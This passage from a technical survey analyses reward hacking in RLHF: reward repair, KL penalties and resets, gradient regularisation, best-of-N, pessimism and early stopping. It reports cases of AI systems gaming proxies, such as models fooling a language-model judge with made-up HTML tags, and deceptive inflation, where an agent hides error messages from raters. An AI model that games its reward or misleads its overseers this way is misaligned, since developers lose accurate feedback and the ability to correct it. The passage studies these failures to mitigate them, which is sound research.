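Many corrections can fit the same answers, so the method adds two penalties. The first discourages changes where the proxy already agreed with the rater. The second applies where they disagreed, and it favours lowering the score of the rejected behaviour over raising the score of the preferred one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues designed this for proxies that score some behaviour too highly, which they consider the most common cause of reward hacking. In the original honest-or-hack example, with honest work as the reference, raters would mostly reject the hack, and its score would fall from 0.6 to below 0.5.

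The square-root bound on true regret covers one version of the method. Each round's regret is the average shortfall of the two policies the method runs. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward, and that the true reward of a whole run is a weighted sum of known, bounded features with unknown, bounded weights.

This version tracks which policies could still be optimal and finds the pair whose comparison would be most informative. It compares the trained policy with the reference policy unless that would be much less informative than comparing the pair, in which case it compares the pair instead. This fallback prevents the method from repeatedly making comparisons that reveal little.

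The bound can be very large in practice. It contains a factor that grows roughly exponentially with the possible difference in reward between two runs, because a rater who sees a large difference almost always gives the same answer and so reveals little about its size. For a difference of 10, this factor is about 22,000. The bound on average regret would then take hundreds of millions of rounds to fall to around one point.

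### How the repair method performed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their method on four simulated tasks: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, controlling cars on a motorway and watering tomatoes in a small grid. Each task had a proxy reward that led to reward hacking. In the motorway task, the proxy rewarded average speed, and the trained cars blocked the slip road so nobody could join the traffic. The raters were also simulated, with their answers generated from the true reward using the Bradley-Terry model. Each round used between 361 and 6,241 comparisons.

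On all four tasks, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. It also beat an approach that needs no new feedback, training on the faulty proxy with a penalty for leaving the reference policy. On every task except the motorway, its lead over each alternative was statistically significant at some point in training. It worked about as well with a random reference policy.

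However, the square-root bound doesn't cover the version they tested. Tracking all the policies that could still be optimal is impractical in tasks this complex, so they removed the fallback and always compared the trained policy with the reference. For this version, they prove only that once the trained policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference. That proof relies on different assumptions, including that raters never make mistakes.

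The simpler version can get stuck on a policy that isn't the best one. Suppose the best way of working has a true reward of 0.9 but a proxy score of 0.3, and the reference policy is worse than honest work on both scales. After the method has lowered the hack's score, the trained policy works honestly. Raters prefer it to the reference, as the corrected proxy predicts, so the method changes nothing further and never tries the best option. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a similar case.

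Their other tests showed further limits. In the tomato task, performance fell when they made the rater's answers noisier, so that a pair previously judged correctly 90 per cent of the time was judged correctly only 75 per cent of the time. The method also failed to reach near-optimal performance when the initial proxy was random. In the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made true performance worse, so the repair had not removed every error that further optimisation could exploit.

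### When raters are fooled

All these guarantees require the raters' answers to depend on the true reward. Suppose the raters see only what the original grader saw, and the odd method appears to them to be worth 0.6. They prefer it to honest work 52.5 per cent of the time, whether it is a cheat or an improvement. The game is hopeless again, and more answers only make the learner more certain that the odd method is better by 0.1. The square-root bound for reward repair still holds if the perceived reward meets the other assumptions, but it applies to regret measured by the perceived reward.

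*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) studies raters who see only part of what happened. It compares the policy that scores best with these raters to the policy that is truly best. If neither policy is optimal by the other's standard, the one that scores best must show what the paper calls deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. Deceptive inflation means causing the raters to overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would. For example, a coding agent might hide error messages. Overjustification means sacrificing true reward to make its good work more visible. The same agent might spend its time writing long progress reports.

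As with corrupted expert advice, occasional mistakes by raters do less damage than constant ones. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) adds up how far the raters' preferences deviate from those the true reward would produce, and proves upper and lower bounds on regret that depend on this total in the same way. A trick that fools the raters in every episode keeps adding to the total, and hiring more raters doesn't help if the trick fools them all.

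If raters can see through the trick, the learner again sees 73 per cent of answers favour honest work in one world and 40 per cent in the other. For the coding agent, this might mean showing raters the full error logs. The time they spend reading the logs is then an inspection cost, like c in the example.

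## How the strength of regularisation changes the drift to the proxy

When no feedback corrects the proxy, the learner's own regulariser might still limit hacking, because a learner that has to spread its weight can't hack all the time. Whether this helps depends on the size of the penalty relative to the reward.

### A penalty that fades

In the honest-or-hack example, dividing the logit learner's FTRL objective by the number of rounds doesn't change which probabilities are best. If $\bar u_i$ is the average proxy payoff of option $i$ over T rounds, the learner maximises

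$$\sum_i x_i\bar u_i-\frac{\eta}{T}\sum_i x_i\ln x_i.$$

The penalty therefore has a weight of η/T per round. The tuning in Melo's theorem makes η grow with the square root of T, so this weight shrinks towards zero. It is 0.0085 for 10,000 rounds and 0.00085 for a million, while the hack's advantage stays at 0.1 per round.

That example began with an even split between honest work and hacking. Developers usually start from a model that already behaves fairly well, so suppose that the reference policy hacks only 1 per cent of the time. The regulariser can then be η times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy,

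$$\mathrm{KL}(x\,\|\,x^{\text{ref}})=\sum_i x_i\ln\frac{x_i}{x_i^{\text{ref}}},$$

which is zero when the two policies match and grows as they separate. For the logit learner, this is the same as giving honest work a head start of η ln 99, or about 390 points. The hack gains 0.1 a round, so it catches up near round 3,900. By round 10,000 the learner hacks 99.9 per cent of the time, and in expectation it has hacked in about 6,090 rounds. It is still a no-regret learner. Its proxy regret is about 391, and the earlier proof, adjusted for the head start, gives a bound of 450.

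The head start matters less in a longer run. Over a million rounds, the head start is ten times as large, but the hack catches up after 4 per cent of the run instead of 39 per cent.

### A penalty that stays

Training from human feedback usually applies the penalty to every answer. It looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\sum_i\pi_i\tilde u_i-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{ref}}),$$

where the penalty weight β stays fixed however long training lasts. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one option to another must leave this sum unchanged. So $\tilde u_i-\beta\ln(\pi_i/\pi_i^{\text{ref}})$ must be the same for every option, which gives

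$$\pi_i\;\propto\;\pi_i^{\text{ref}}\,e^{\tilde u_i/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1, the hack's advantage of 0.1 multiplies its odds by e, from 1 in 99 to 2.7 in 99. Hacking settles at about 2.7 per cent and stays there. (Developers estimate the penalty from sampled answers and often clip extreme values, as Tang, Chen and He (2026) discuss in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, so real training only approximates this optimum.)

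The two penalties have the same form, but FTRL subtracts its penalty once from the sum of all past payoffs, while the penalty weighted by β applies in every round. The FTRL penalty for always hacking would be η ln 100, or 391 points, against an advantage that reaches 1,000 points by the last round. With β = 0.1, the penalty for always hacking would be 0.46 per round, which is more than the advantage of 0.1 per round. A fixed β is equivalent to an η in FTRL that grows in proportion to the number of rounds, which is too fast for Hannan consistency.

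A system that follows the fixed-β optimum for 10,000 rounds has a true regret of only about 267. Its proxy regret is about 973 and grows in proportion to T. This growth is unavoidable for a system that rarely hacks, because any learner whose average proxy regret vanishes must end up hacking in nearly every round. However, the system also forgoes real improvements. If the odd method were truly worth 0.9, the same policy would still use it only 2.7 per cent of the time and would lose 0.39 a round.

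The fixed penalty limits hacking only if the reference policy is good and the proxy's error is modest relative to β. If the reference policy hacks half the time, the same β results in hacking 73 per cent of the time. If the reference policy is the original one but the hack scores 1.0 instead of 0.6, the rate is 60 per cent.

### Regret on the penalised objective

A learner with a fixed β can still have vanishing regret on the penalised objective, which is proxy reward minus the KL penalty. The benchmark is then the policy that hacks 2.7 per cent of the time. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proved that this regret need only grow logarithmically with the number of rounds, even when the learner has to discover the rewards by trying options.

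The penalty makes such slow growth possible because it rounds off the top of the objective. Near a rounded top, a small error in the estimated rewards lowers the objective by an amount proportional to the error squared. Squared errors shrink roughly as 1/t, so their sum over T rounds is about ln T. Without the penalty, the loss in each round is proportional to the error itself, and the total grows like √T.

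Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, worked out how strong the penalty must be to slow the growth of regret. For K options with fixed average rewards, penalised regret is at most of order $(K/\beta)\ln^2T$, up to other logarithmic factors, as long as β is at least $\sqrt{K/T}$. Below that threshold the penalty is too weak to matter, and regret grows like $\sqrt{KT}$, as it does in ordinary bandit problems. Going from 10,000 rounds to a million multiplies $\ln^2T$ by 2.25 and $\sqrt{T}$ by ten. With two options and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is 0.014. The no-regret tuning sets β to 0.0085, which is below the threshold and stays below it as T grows, because both shrink at the same rate.

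A strong penalty also makes exploration easier. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (Wang, Hong and Wang, 2026) analyses a learner that plugs its current reward estimates into the formula above and samples from the result, with no bonus for trying uncertain options. The learner still keeps trying every option because its policy stays close to a random reference. However, the guarantee contains a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$, which is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. In the paper's small simulation, this learner had lower regret than one with an exploration bonus when the penalty was strong or moderate, and higher regret when the penalty was weak.

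Ji and colleagues caution that an algorithm with logarithmic penalised regret may do poorly on ordinary regret. The fixed-β policy in the example has no penalised regret, yet it gives up 973 points of proxy reward. If the learner sees only a proxy, these theorems describe how quickly it reaches 2.7 per cent hacking, but they don't lower that figure.

### Resetting the reference

Some developers keep the KL penalty but update the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that during long training runs the KL term can dominate the loss, so the model hardly changes any more. To fix this, the developers periodically replace the reference policy with a recent copy of the model being trained.

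If training reaches the optimum in each stage, the effect is easy to calculate. Every stage multiplies the current policy by $e^{\tilde u_i/\beta}$ and rescales it. After k stages,

$$\pi^{(k)}_i\;\propto\;\pi_i^{\text{ref}}\,e^{k\tilde u_i/\beta},$$

which is also the optimum for the original reference with a penalty weight of β/k. The exponent is the proxy reward accumulated over k stages, divided by β. Resetting therefore turns fixed-β training back into the logit learner, with stages in place of rounds.

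| Stages at β = 0.1 | Equivalent single β | Share of hacking | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 6.9% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 60% | −0.10 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 99.6% | −0.50 |

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that, under exact resets, the reward falls short of its maximum by at most β ln C/k, where C is the average number of attempts the starting model needs to produce a best-scoring answer. In the example, the hack is the best-scoring answer, so C is 100 and the bound is 0.46/k. Huang and colleagues regard convergence to the maximum reward as an advantage because they assume the reward is the right one, but with the example's proxy, the model converges to hacking.

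### What happened in summarisation

On this analysis, resets should be no safer than a smaller β. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) derived the same equivalence in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but found that real training did not follow it.

They trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure the true reward. The gold model labelled pairs of summaries, and they trained a separate proxy reward model on those labels. The table gives the share of summaries that the gold model preferred to a reference summary.

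| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets performed much better in three cases and slightly worse in the fourth. For the smallest Pythia model, Ackermann and colleagues also tried a range of fixed penalty weights, and resets achieved a higher gold reward than all of them.

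By this equivalence, a run with resets at β = 0.3 should match a run with a fixed reference at β = 0.06 after about five stages. At that point the two runs had similar proxy rewards, but the run with resets had a much higher gold reward. Ackermann and colleagues then kept the original reference and lowered the penalty weight to β/i in stage i, which gives each stage the same optimum as resetting. This schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than resets.

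The equivalence describes where training would end if every stage reached its optimum, but not the path it takes, which can matter a great deal. Huang and colleagues show that even when the starting model produces a best-scoring answer about once in six attempts, ordinary policy-gradient training with a fixed reference can push the probability of such answers almost to zero while the average reward is still rising. Recovery may then take exponentially many steps. Resetting the reference avoids this by allowing a strong penalty in every stage, which makes each stage's problem easy.

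That may explain why resets speed up training, but it can't be the whole explanation here, because the two runs had earned about the same proxy reward but different amounts of true reward.

### Flat and sharp maxima

Ackermann and colleagues suggest that resets lead training to places where the proxy is more accurate. They argue that reward hacking often exploits a sharp maximum, where a small change in the output would lower the score. For instance, a judge might give a wrong answer full marks because of one odd piece of formatting.

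They argue that if training ends at a flat maximum, where small changes to the model's parameters barely lower the proxy reward, then small changes to the model's outputs barely lower it either. The model therefore seldom produces two similar outputs with very different proxy scores. If similar outputs always have similar true rewards, every such pair reflects an error in the proxy, so fewer pairs mean fewer errors of this kind.

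The last step has a formula. Take pairs of outputs within a distance δ of each other, and suppose that their true rewards can differ by at most Lδ. Let P be the probability that two outputs drawn from the model are this close but have proxy scores more than K apart, with K above Lδ. If σ is the Bradley-Terry formula for the probability of preferring the better output, the proxy's prediction loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at least

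$$2\big(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\big)^2P.$$

For example, with Lδ = 0.5 and K = 2, raters would prefer the better output at most 62 per cent of the time, while the proxy predicts that they would prefer one of the two outputs at least 88 per cent of the time.

The proof requires continuous outputs with bell-shaped random variation, which text doesn't have. It also needs a measure of distance between outputs, which is hard to define for language. The experiments still fit the theory fairly well. In each stage of the summarisation runs, the gradient of the proxy reward (how steeply it rises) first grew. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the maximum became flatter and the proxy's prediction loss fell. Longer stages generally gave better results but needed many more training steps.

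Ackermann and colleagues also used gradient regularisation, which penalises steepness directly by subtracting a multiple of the gradient's squared length from the proxy reward. They estimated the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, moving the parameters slightly along it and computing the gradient again. In one experiment this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

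The benefit of resets was less clear on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preference labels and judged the results. The largest model beat the reference answers 52.8 per cent of the time with an ordinary KL penalty, 49.2 per cent with resets and 59.2 per cent with gradient regularisation. In three repetitions with a mid-sized model, resets beat the KL penalty only once, in the run with the most accurate reward model. The evidence for a striking advantage from resets therefore comes mainly from one summarisation task and one gold model.

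### Fooling a language-model judge

The clearest case of reward hacking in the paper came from school mathematics problems. Ackermann and colleagues trained two Qwen 2.5 models with either a rule-based check of the final answer or a score from a small language model that was given the correct answer. Both set-ups added small rewards for formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Training | Rule-based, 0.5B | Rule-based, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
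|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regulariser | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a regulariser, the larger model trained against the judge lost nearly all its ability to solve the problems. With the smaller model, the judge's scores rose sharply while accuracy peaked early and then declined. Ackermann and colleagues saw outputs with unnecessary brackets and made-up HTML tags that confused the judge.

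The KL penalty prevented the larger model's collapse, but with the more reliable rule-based check it reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 per cent. The same trade-off appears in the honest-or-hack example, because a fixed penalty constrains the model whether or not the reward is misleading.

Gradient regularisation did best in every column, but the comparison was somewhat loosely controlled, because the researchers didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these problems and ran each experiment with the larger model only once. They did try two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for training without a regulariser.

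They also warn that a proxy can have maxima that are flat but wrong, in which case gradient regularisation could encourage reward hacking. The hack in the running example might be one of these. If it scores 0.6 however the system carries it out, small changes in behaviour don't affect the score, so there is no gradient to penalise. The researchers observed the gradient growing as the model began to fool the judge, so a developer might treat a growing gradient as a warning sign, but a flat hack would not produce one.

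### Many hacks that resemble each other

Changing the distribution of the random shocks also changes the regulariser. Suppose a system can work honestly or use any of 99 equivalent hacks, such as one trick phrased 99 ways. A logit learner starts by giving all 100 options equal probability, so it hacks 99 per cent of the time before it has learned anything.

A nested logit learner can put the 99 hacks in one nest. When their total payoffs are equal, the nest's weight relative to honest work is $99^\lambda$. With λ = 0.1 this is 1.58, so the learner starts out hacking about 61 per cent of the time. Because the hacks' shocks are highly correlated, 99 hacks are only slightly more likely than one to produce a large shock.

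If each hack again scores 0.1 more than honest work, both learners' odds of hacking grow at the same rate for a given η. With η = 84.9, the nested learner takes about 3,500 rounds to reach a 99 per cent chance of hacking, which is where the logit learner began. By round 10,000, both hack almost all the time.

*Nested replicator dynamics, nested logit choice, and similarity-based learning* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2024) proves a general version of this result. In its model, people occasionally compare their choice with someone else's, usually someone who made a similar choice, and may switch if that person is doing better. The resulting dynamics match those of a nested logit learner in continuous time. An option that always earns less than some other option can become more common for a while if similar options are doing badly, but it eventually dies out. Similarity affects only how long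 this takes. Honest work always earns less than the hack on the proxy, so it eventually dies out.

Nesting is more useful when the proxy ranks honest work first. If each hack scored 0.1 less than honest work, the logit learner would hack in about 3,900 rounds before it learned to prefer honest work, and the nested learner in about 800. To group the hacks, the designer only has to know that they resemble each other, not that they are bad. But grouping can also increase hacking. With 99 equivalent ways of working honestly and one hack, the logit learner starts out hacking 1 per cent of the time, and the nested learner 39 per cent.

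These different starting points have a lasting effect only if the penalty persists. With a fixed weight of 0.1 per round, the system with 99 hacks would settle at 99.6 per cent hacking under the logit regulariser and 81 per cent under nested logit.

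## Bounds on the loss of true reward near a reference policy

With a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, the system in the honest-or-hack example settled at 2.7 per cent hacking. Calculating that figure required both the true and proxy reward functions, but a developer usually has only the proxy. Some guarantees don't need both functions and rely instead on a trusted reference policy, a limit on how far training moves away from it and, in most cases, evidence that the proxy is accurate for the reference policy's behaviour.

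### Two inequalities

Let J(π) be the expected true reward of a policy π, and suppose that true rewards lie in a range of width W. Changing the policy moves probability from some options to others. If the total amount moved is δ, expected true reward can change by at most Wδ. Pinsker's inequality states that δ is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so

$$\big|J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{ref}})\big|\;\le\;W\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{ref}})}.$$

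In the example, W is 1 and the policy that hacks 2.7 per cent of the time has a KL divergence of 0.0097 from the reference policy. Its true reward is therefore at most 0.070 below the reference policy's, and the actual loss is 0.017.

This bound holds however bad the proxy is, but it becomes useless once the divergence reaches 2, and a policy that always hacks has a divergence of 4.6. It also never shows that training has improved anything. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a proxy can do without making the proxy better. The paper adds that some recent large-scale training uses no KL penalty.

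To show an improvement, one has to know something about the proxy's errors. The gain in true reward is the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in average proxy error. If $\bar e$ is the average error under the reference policy, that rise is

$$\sum_i \pi^{\text{ref}}_i\Big(\frac{\pi_i}{\pi^{\text{ref}}_i}-1\Big)(e_i-\bar e)\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{ref}})\;\mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(e)}.$$

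The right-hand side comes from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the two factors' average squares. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of $(\pi_i/\pi^{\text{ref}}_i-1)^2$ under the reference policy.

Suppose training takes the system from 1 per cent hacking to 5 per cent. The hack's proxy error is 1.1, so average error rises by 0.04 × 1.1 = 0.044. The chi-squared divergence is 0.1616 and the variance of the error under the reference is 0.01198. The bound is the square root of their product, which is also 0.044. With two options, the bound is exact for any move towards the overrated one. Proxy reward rises by 0.004, so true reward falls by 0.040.

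A developer can estimate the variance by sampling the reference policy's outputs and checking them carefully, but the sample may miss rare hacks. If the reference policy hacks 1 per cent of the time, a sample of 100 outputs has a 37 per cent chance of containing no hack, and the proxy would then look perfect. If the reference policy never hacks, the divergence becomes infinite once the trained policy hacks at all, and the inequality no longer limits the loss of true reward.

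Both inequalities apply to any policy, regardless of how it was learned, and do not involve regret. A no-regret learner on this proxy ends up with a chi-squared divergence of 99.

### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) base their definition of reward hacking in *Correlated Proxies* on the same idea. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward for the behaviour the designers have in mind. A proxy is r-correlated if it has a correlation of r > 0 with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

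The honest-or-hack proxy doesn't qualify because it ranks its only two options in the wrong order, so its correlation is −1. Adding a third option gives a more typical case.

| Option | Share under the reference | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sloppy work | 49.5% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Careful work | 49.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Hack | 1% | 0.6 | −0.5 |

The correlation under the reference policy is now about 0.60, because the proxy correctly distinguishes sloppy work from careful work. Maximising the proxy still leads to hacking all the time, which lowers true reward from 0.391 to −0.5.

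Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. Let $z$ be the gain in proxy reward over the reference policy, divided by the proxy's standard deviation under the reference, and let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward. Then

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\frac{\sigma}{r}\Big(z-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

A policy that does sloppy work 24.6 per cent of the time, does careful work 73.4 per cent of the time and hacks the other 2.0 per cent has a true reward of 0.431, a gain of 0.040. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.022.

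Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tighten the bound. They consider every reward function that has the given correlation with the proxy, work out which would be worst for a given policy, and train the policy to do as well as possible in that worst case. Their bound is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\sigma\Big(r z-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-z^2}\Big),$$

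which guarantees the whole 0.040 in the example. Both bounds turn positive at the same point, when $z$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, so they certify the same policies as improvements. Liu and colleagues only certify larger ones. In their experiments, their policies had better worst-case returns than those from Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Where the reference policy never goes, however, the worst reward can be as low as one likes, and neither theorem covers a policy that goes there.

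In tasks with many steps, the choice of which distributions the penalty compares matters. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies would take in each state. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often the policies visit each state and take each action there. In their insulin task, the proxy reward favors spending less on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the reference under the usual penalty, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost all penalties that compare only actions fail to give a general lower bound on the change in true reward.

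They tested both kinds of penalty on the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used, and on a chatbot whose true reward came from a larger reward model. These are median true rewards over five runs.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
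| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, chi-squared on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | not run |

Without a penalty, every system ended up with far less true reward than its reference policy. In the insulin task, most of the improvement came from comparing visits instead of actions, and a KL penalty on visits reached −48.9. In the tomato task, using chi-squared instead of KL mattered more, since KL on visits reached only 6.86. The chatbot gives a single answer, so comparing actions is the same as comparing visits, and the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the variation between KL runs. The table makes all the penalties look better than they would in practice, because it shows results for the penalty weight that gave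 the highest true reward, and a developer with only a proxy couldn't choose the weight that way.

### The best of N answers

A developer can also optimise a proxy without any training, by drawing N answers from the reference policy and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. With the three options above, this "best-of-N" sampling selects a hack whenever the N answers include one.

| N | Share of hacking | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
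|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.402 | 0.391 |
| 2 | 2% | 0.453 | 0.431 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.492 | 0.449 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.509 | 0.404 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.563 | −0.134 |

The first few draws mostly replace sloppy answers with careful ones. Once the candidates almost certainly include a careful answer, further draws only make a hack more likely.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a general version of this. Let ε² be the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely as it was, so by Cauchy-Schwarz the average size of the error can grow to at most ε√N. The other ingredient is coverage, which measures how readily the reference policy produces the answers of a good comparison policy π*:

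$$C=\sum_i \pi^*_i\,\frac{\pi^*_i}{\pi^{\text{ref}}_i}.$$

This equals 1 plus the chi-squared divergence of π* from the reference. (Huang and colleagues define that divergence as half the usual one, so a factor of 2 appears in their version.) For a policy that always works carefully, C is 1/0.495, or about 2. Ignoring constants and a logarithm, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the regret of best-of-N relative to π* is at most

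$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N.$$

The first term falls with N because good answers become easier to find, and the second rises because errors become easier to find too. Huang and colleagues also construct problems in which regret actually grows like ε√N.

No method can avoid the dependence on coverage, because for any algorithm there is a problem on which regret is at least ε√C/4. With C = 16 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.1. Even with the ideal N, best-of-N can have regret of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε, which for ε = 0.01 means 0.046 instead of 0.01, again ignoring constants. Best-of-N does nearly as well as possible if the reference policy covers every answer of π* well, and not just most of them.

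### Pessimism about high scores

Huang and colleagues' own algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, is designed to sample from the policy that maximises proxy reward minus β times their chi-squared divergence. That policy has the form

$$\pi_i=\pi^{\text{ref}}_i\,\max\Big\{0,\frac{\tilde u_i-\lambda}{\beta}\Big\},$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm draws N answers to estimate λ, then draws more and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, stopping at the first acceptance.

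A chi-squared penalty makes the weights rise linearly with the score, rather than exponentially as a KL penalty does. For scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared policy makes an answer at most 11 times as likely as it was under the reference policy, while the KL policy can make it about 22,000 times as likely. In the three-option example, the chi-squared policy with β = 0.1 hacks 3.0 per cent of the time and has a true reward of 0.470, which is higher than best-of-N reaches at any N.

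With a suitable β, the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant. Drawing more answers no longer does harm, because β alone determines how far the policy moves from the reference. But choosing β well requires some knowledge of ε and C, and a very small β still leads to reward hacking.

The researchers tested the pessimistic algorithm on questions from three benchmarks, using a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, and four reward models. With 8,192 candidates and the weakest reward model, best-of-N reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems (GSM8K) by 5.6 per cent relative to the language model alone, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9 per cent. The pessimistic algorithm had the higher average in eight of the twelve combinations of benchmark and reward model, but many differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured it somewhat,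 because the researchers tuned its parameter β but left best-of-N at 8,192 candidates.

Another form of pessimism lowers a score when the reward model is unsure of it. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive how large the deduction should be. If the reward model's uncertainty about an answer follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², the adjusted score is

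$$\mu-\frac{s^2}{2\beta}.$$

If the hack scores 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and β is 0.1, its adjusted score is 0.4, below a confidently scored 0.5 for careful work. But the adjustment doesn't lower the hack's score if the reward model gives it a wrong score with no uncertainty. Uncertainty estimates are also rough. Developers often get them from disagreement among a handful of reward models, and with five models the estimated variance is typically off by about 71 per cent.

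### A high win rate can hide a loss

Developers often report a method's win rate, which is how often its answers beat the reference policy's. If the proxy decides which answer wins and there are no ties, the win rate of best-of-N is exactly N/(N + 1). The N candidates and the reference's one answer are independent draws from the same policy, so each is equally likely to score highest, and the reference wins one time in N + 1. With 100 candidates, the win rate is about 99 per cent, regardless of the answers' true reward.

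In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) contrast this with Huang and colleagues' result that true regret can grow like √N. Their own method adds a Gumbel shock to each candidate's score before picking the highest. The shocks are meant to protect the privacy of the people whose preferences trained the reward model, and they also make the method equivalent to applying the logit rule to N sampled answers. As N grows, the method approaches the KL-penalised policy with β equal to the scale of the shocks. With a scale of 0.1 and unlimited candidates, the system in the three-option example would hack 4.6 per cent of the time instead of always. In FTRL, by contrast, the score totals eventually outgrow the shocks.

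Shocks also limit how much the proxy overestimates the chosen answer. If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the overestimate under best-of-N can grow like $s\sqrt{\ln N}$, while with shocks of scale η it levels off at s²/η. (The printed proposition has s divided by log N, which would shrink as N grows, but the proof has the correct form.) For s = η = 0.2 and equally good answers, the overestimate without shocks is about 0.50 at N = 100 and 0.77 at N = 10,000, while with shocks it is at most 0.20. No true reward is lost in this example, so a large overestimate does not imply regret.

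If the errors are normally distributed, Jain and colleagues' method also matches the lower bound on regret. Without that assumption, the guarantee is much weaker, because a KL-penalised policy can concentrate on a few badly overrated answers. In their tests on GSM8K with the weakest reward model, plain best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.2 per cent, while the version with shocks raised it by 0.3 per cent. With one of the better reward models, plain best-of-N did slightly better than the version with shocks.

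### Stopping early

Training passes through many intermediate policies, so a developer could also stop before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses geometry to work out when to stop.

Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. These points form a solid with flat faces, and each reward function defines the direction in which its expected reward rises fastest. If the directions for the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, training that starts inside the solid can move straight along the proxy's direction and raise the true reward too. Eventually it reaches a face and must move along it. This new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward. Each further face changes the direction again and makes the proxy rise more slowly.

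If the true reward is known to lie within an angle θ of the proxy, a step cannot reduce the true reward as long as the proxy's increase per unit of distance is at least sin θ times its maximum. For θ = 30 degrees, training should stop once the proxy is rising at less than half its maximum rate. The path is then more than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction, so it could be more than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction, in which case the true reward would fall.

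Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments, such as grids and random decision problems. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of their experiments. The stopping rule prevented every such fall, but it lost 10 to 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. This happens because the rule stops training as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even if the actual one would keep rising.

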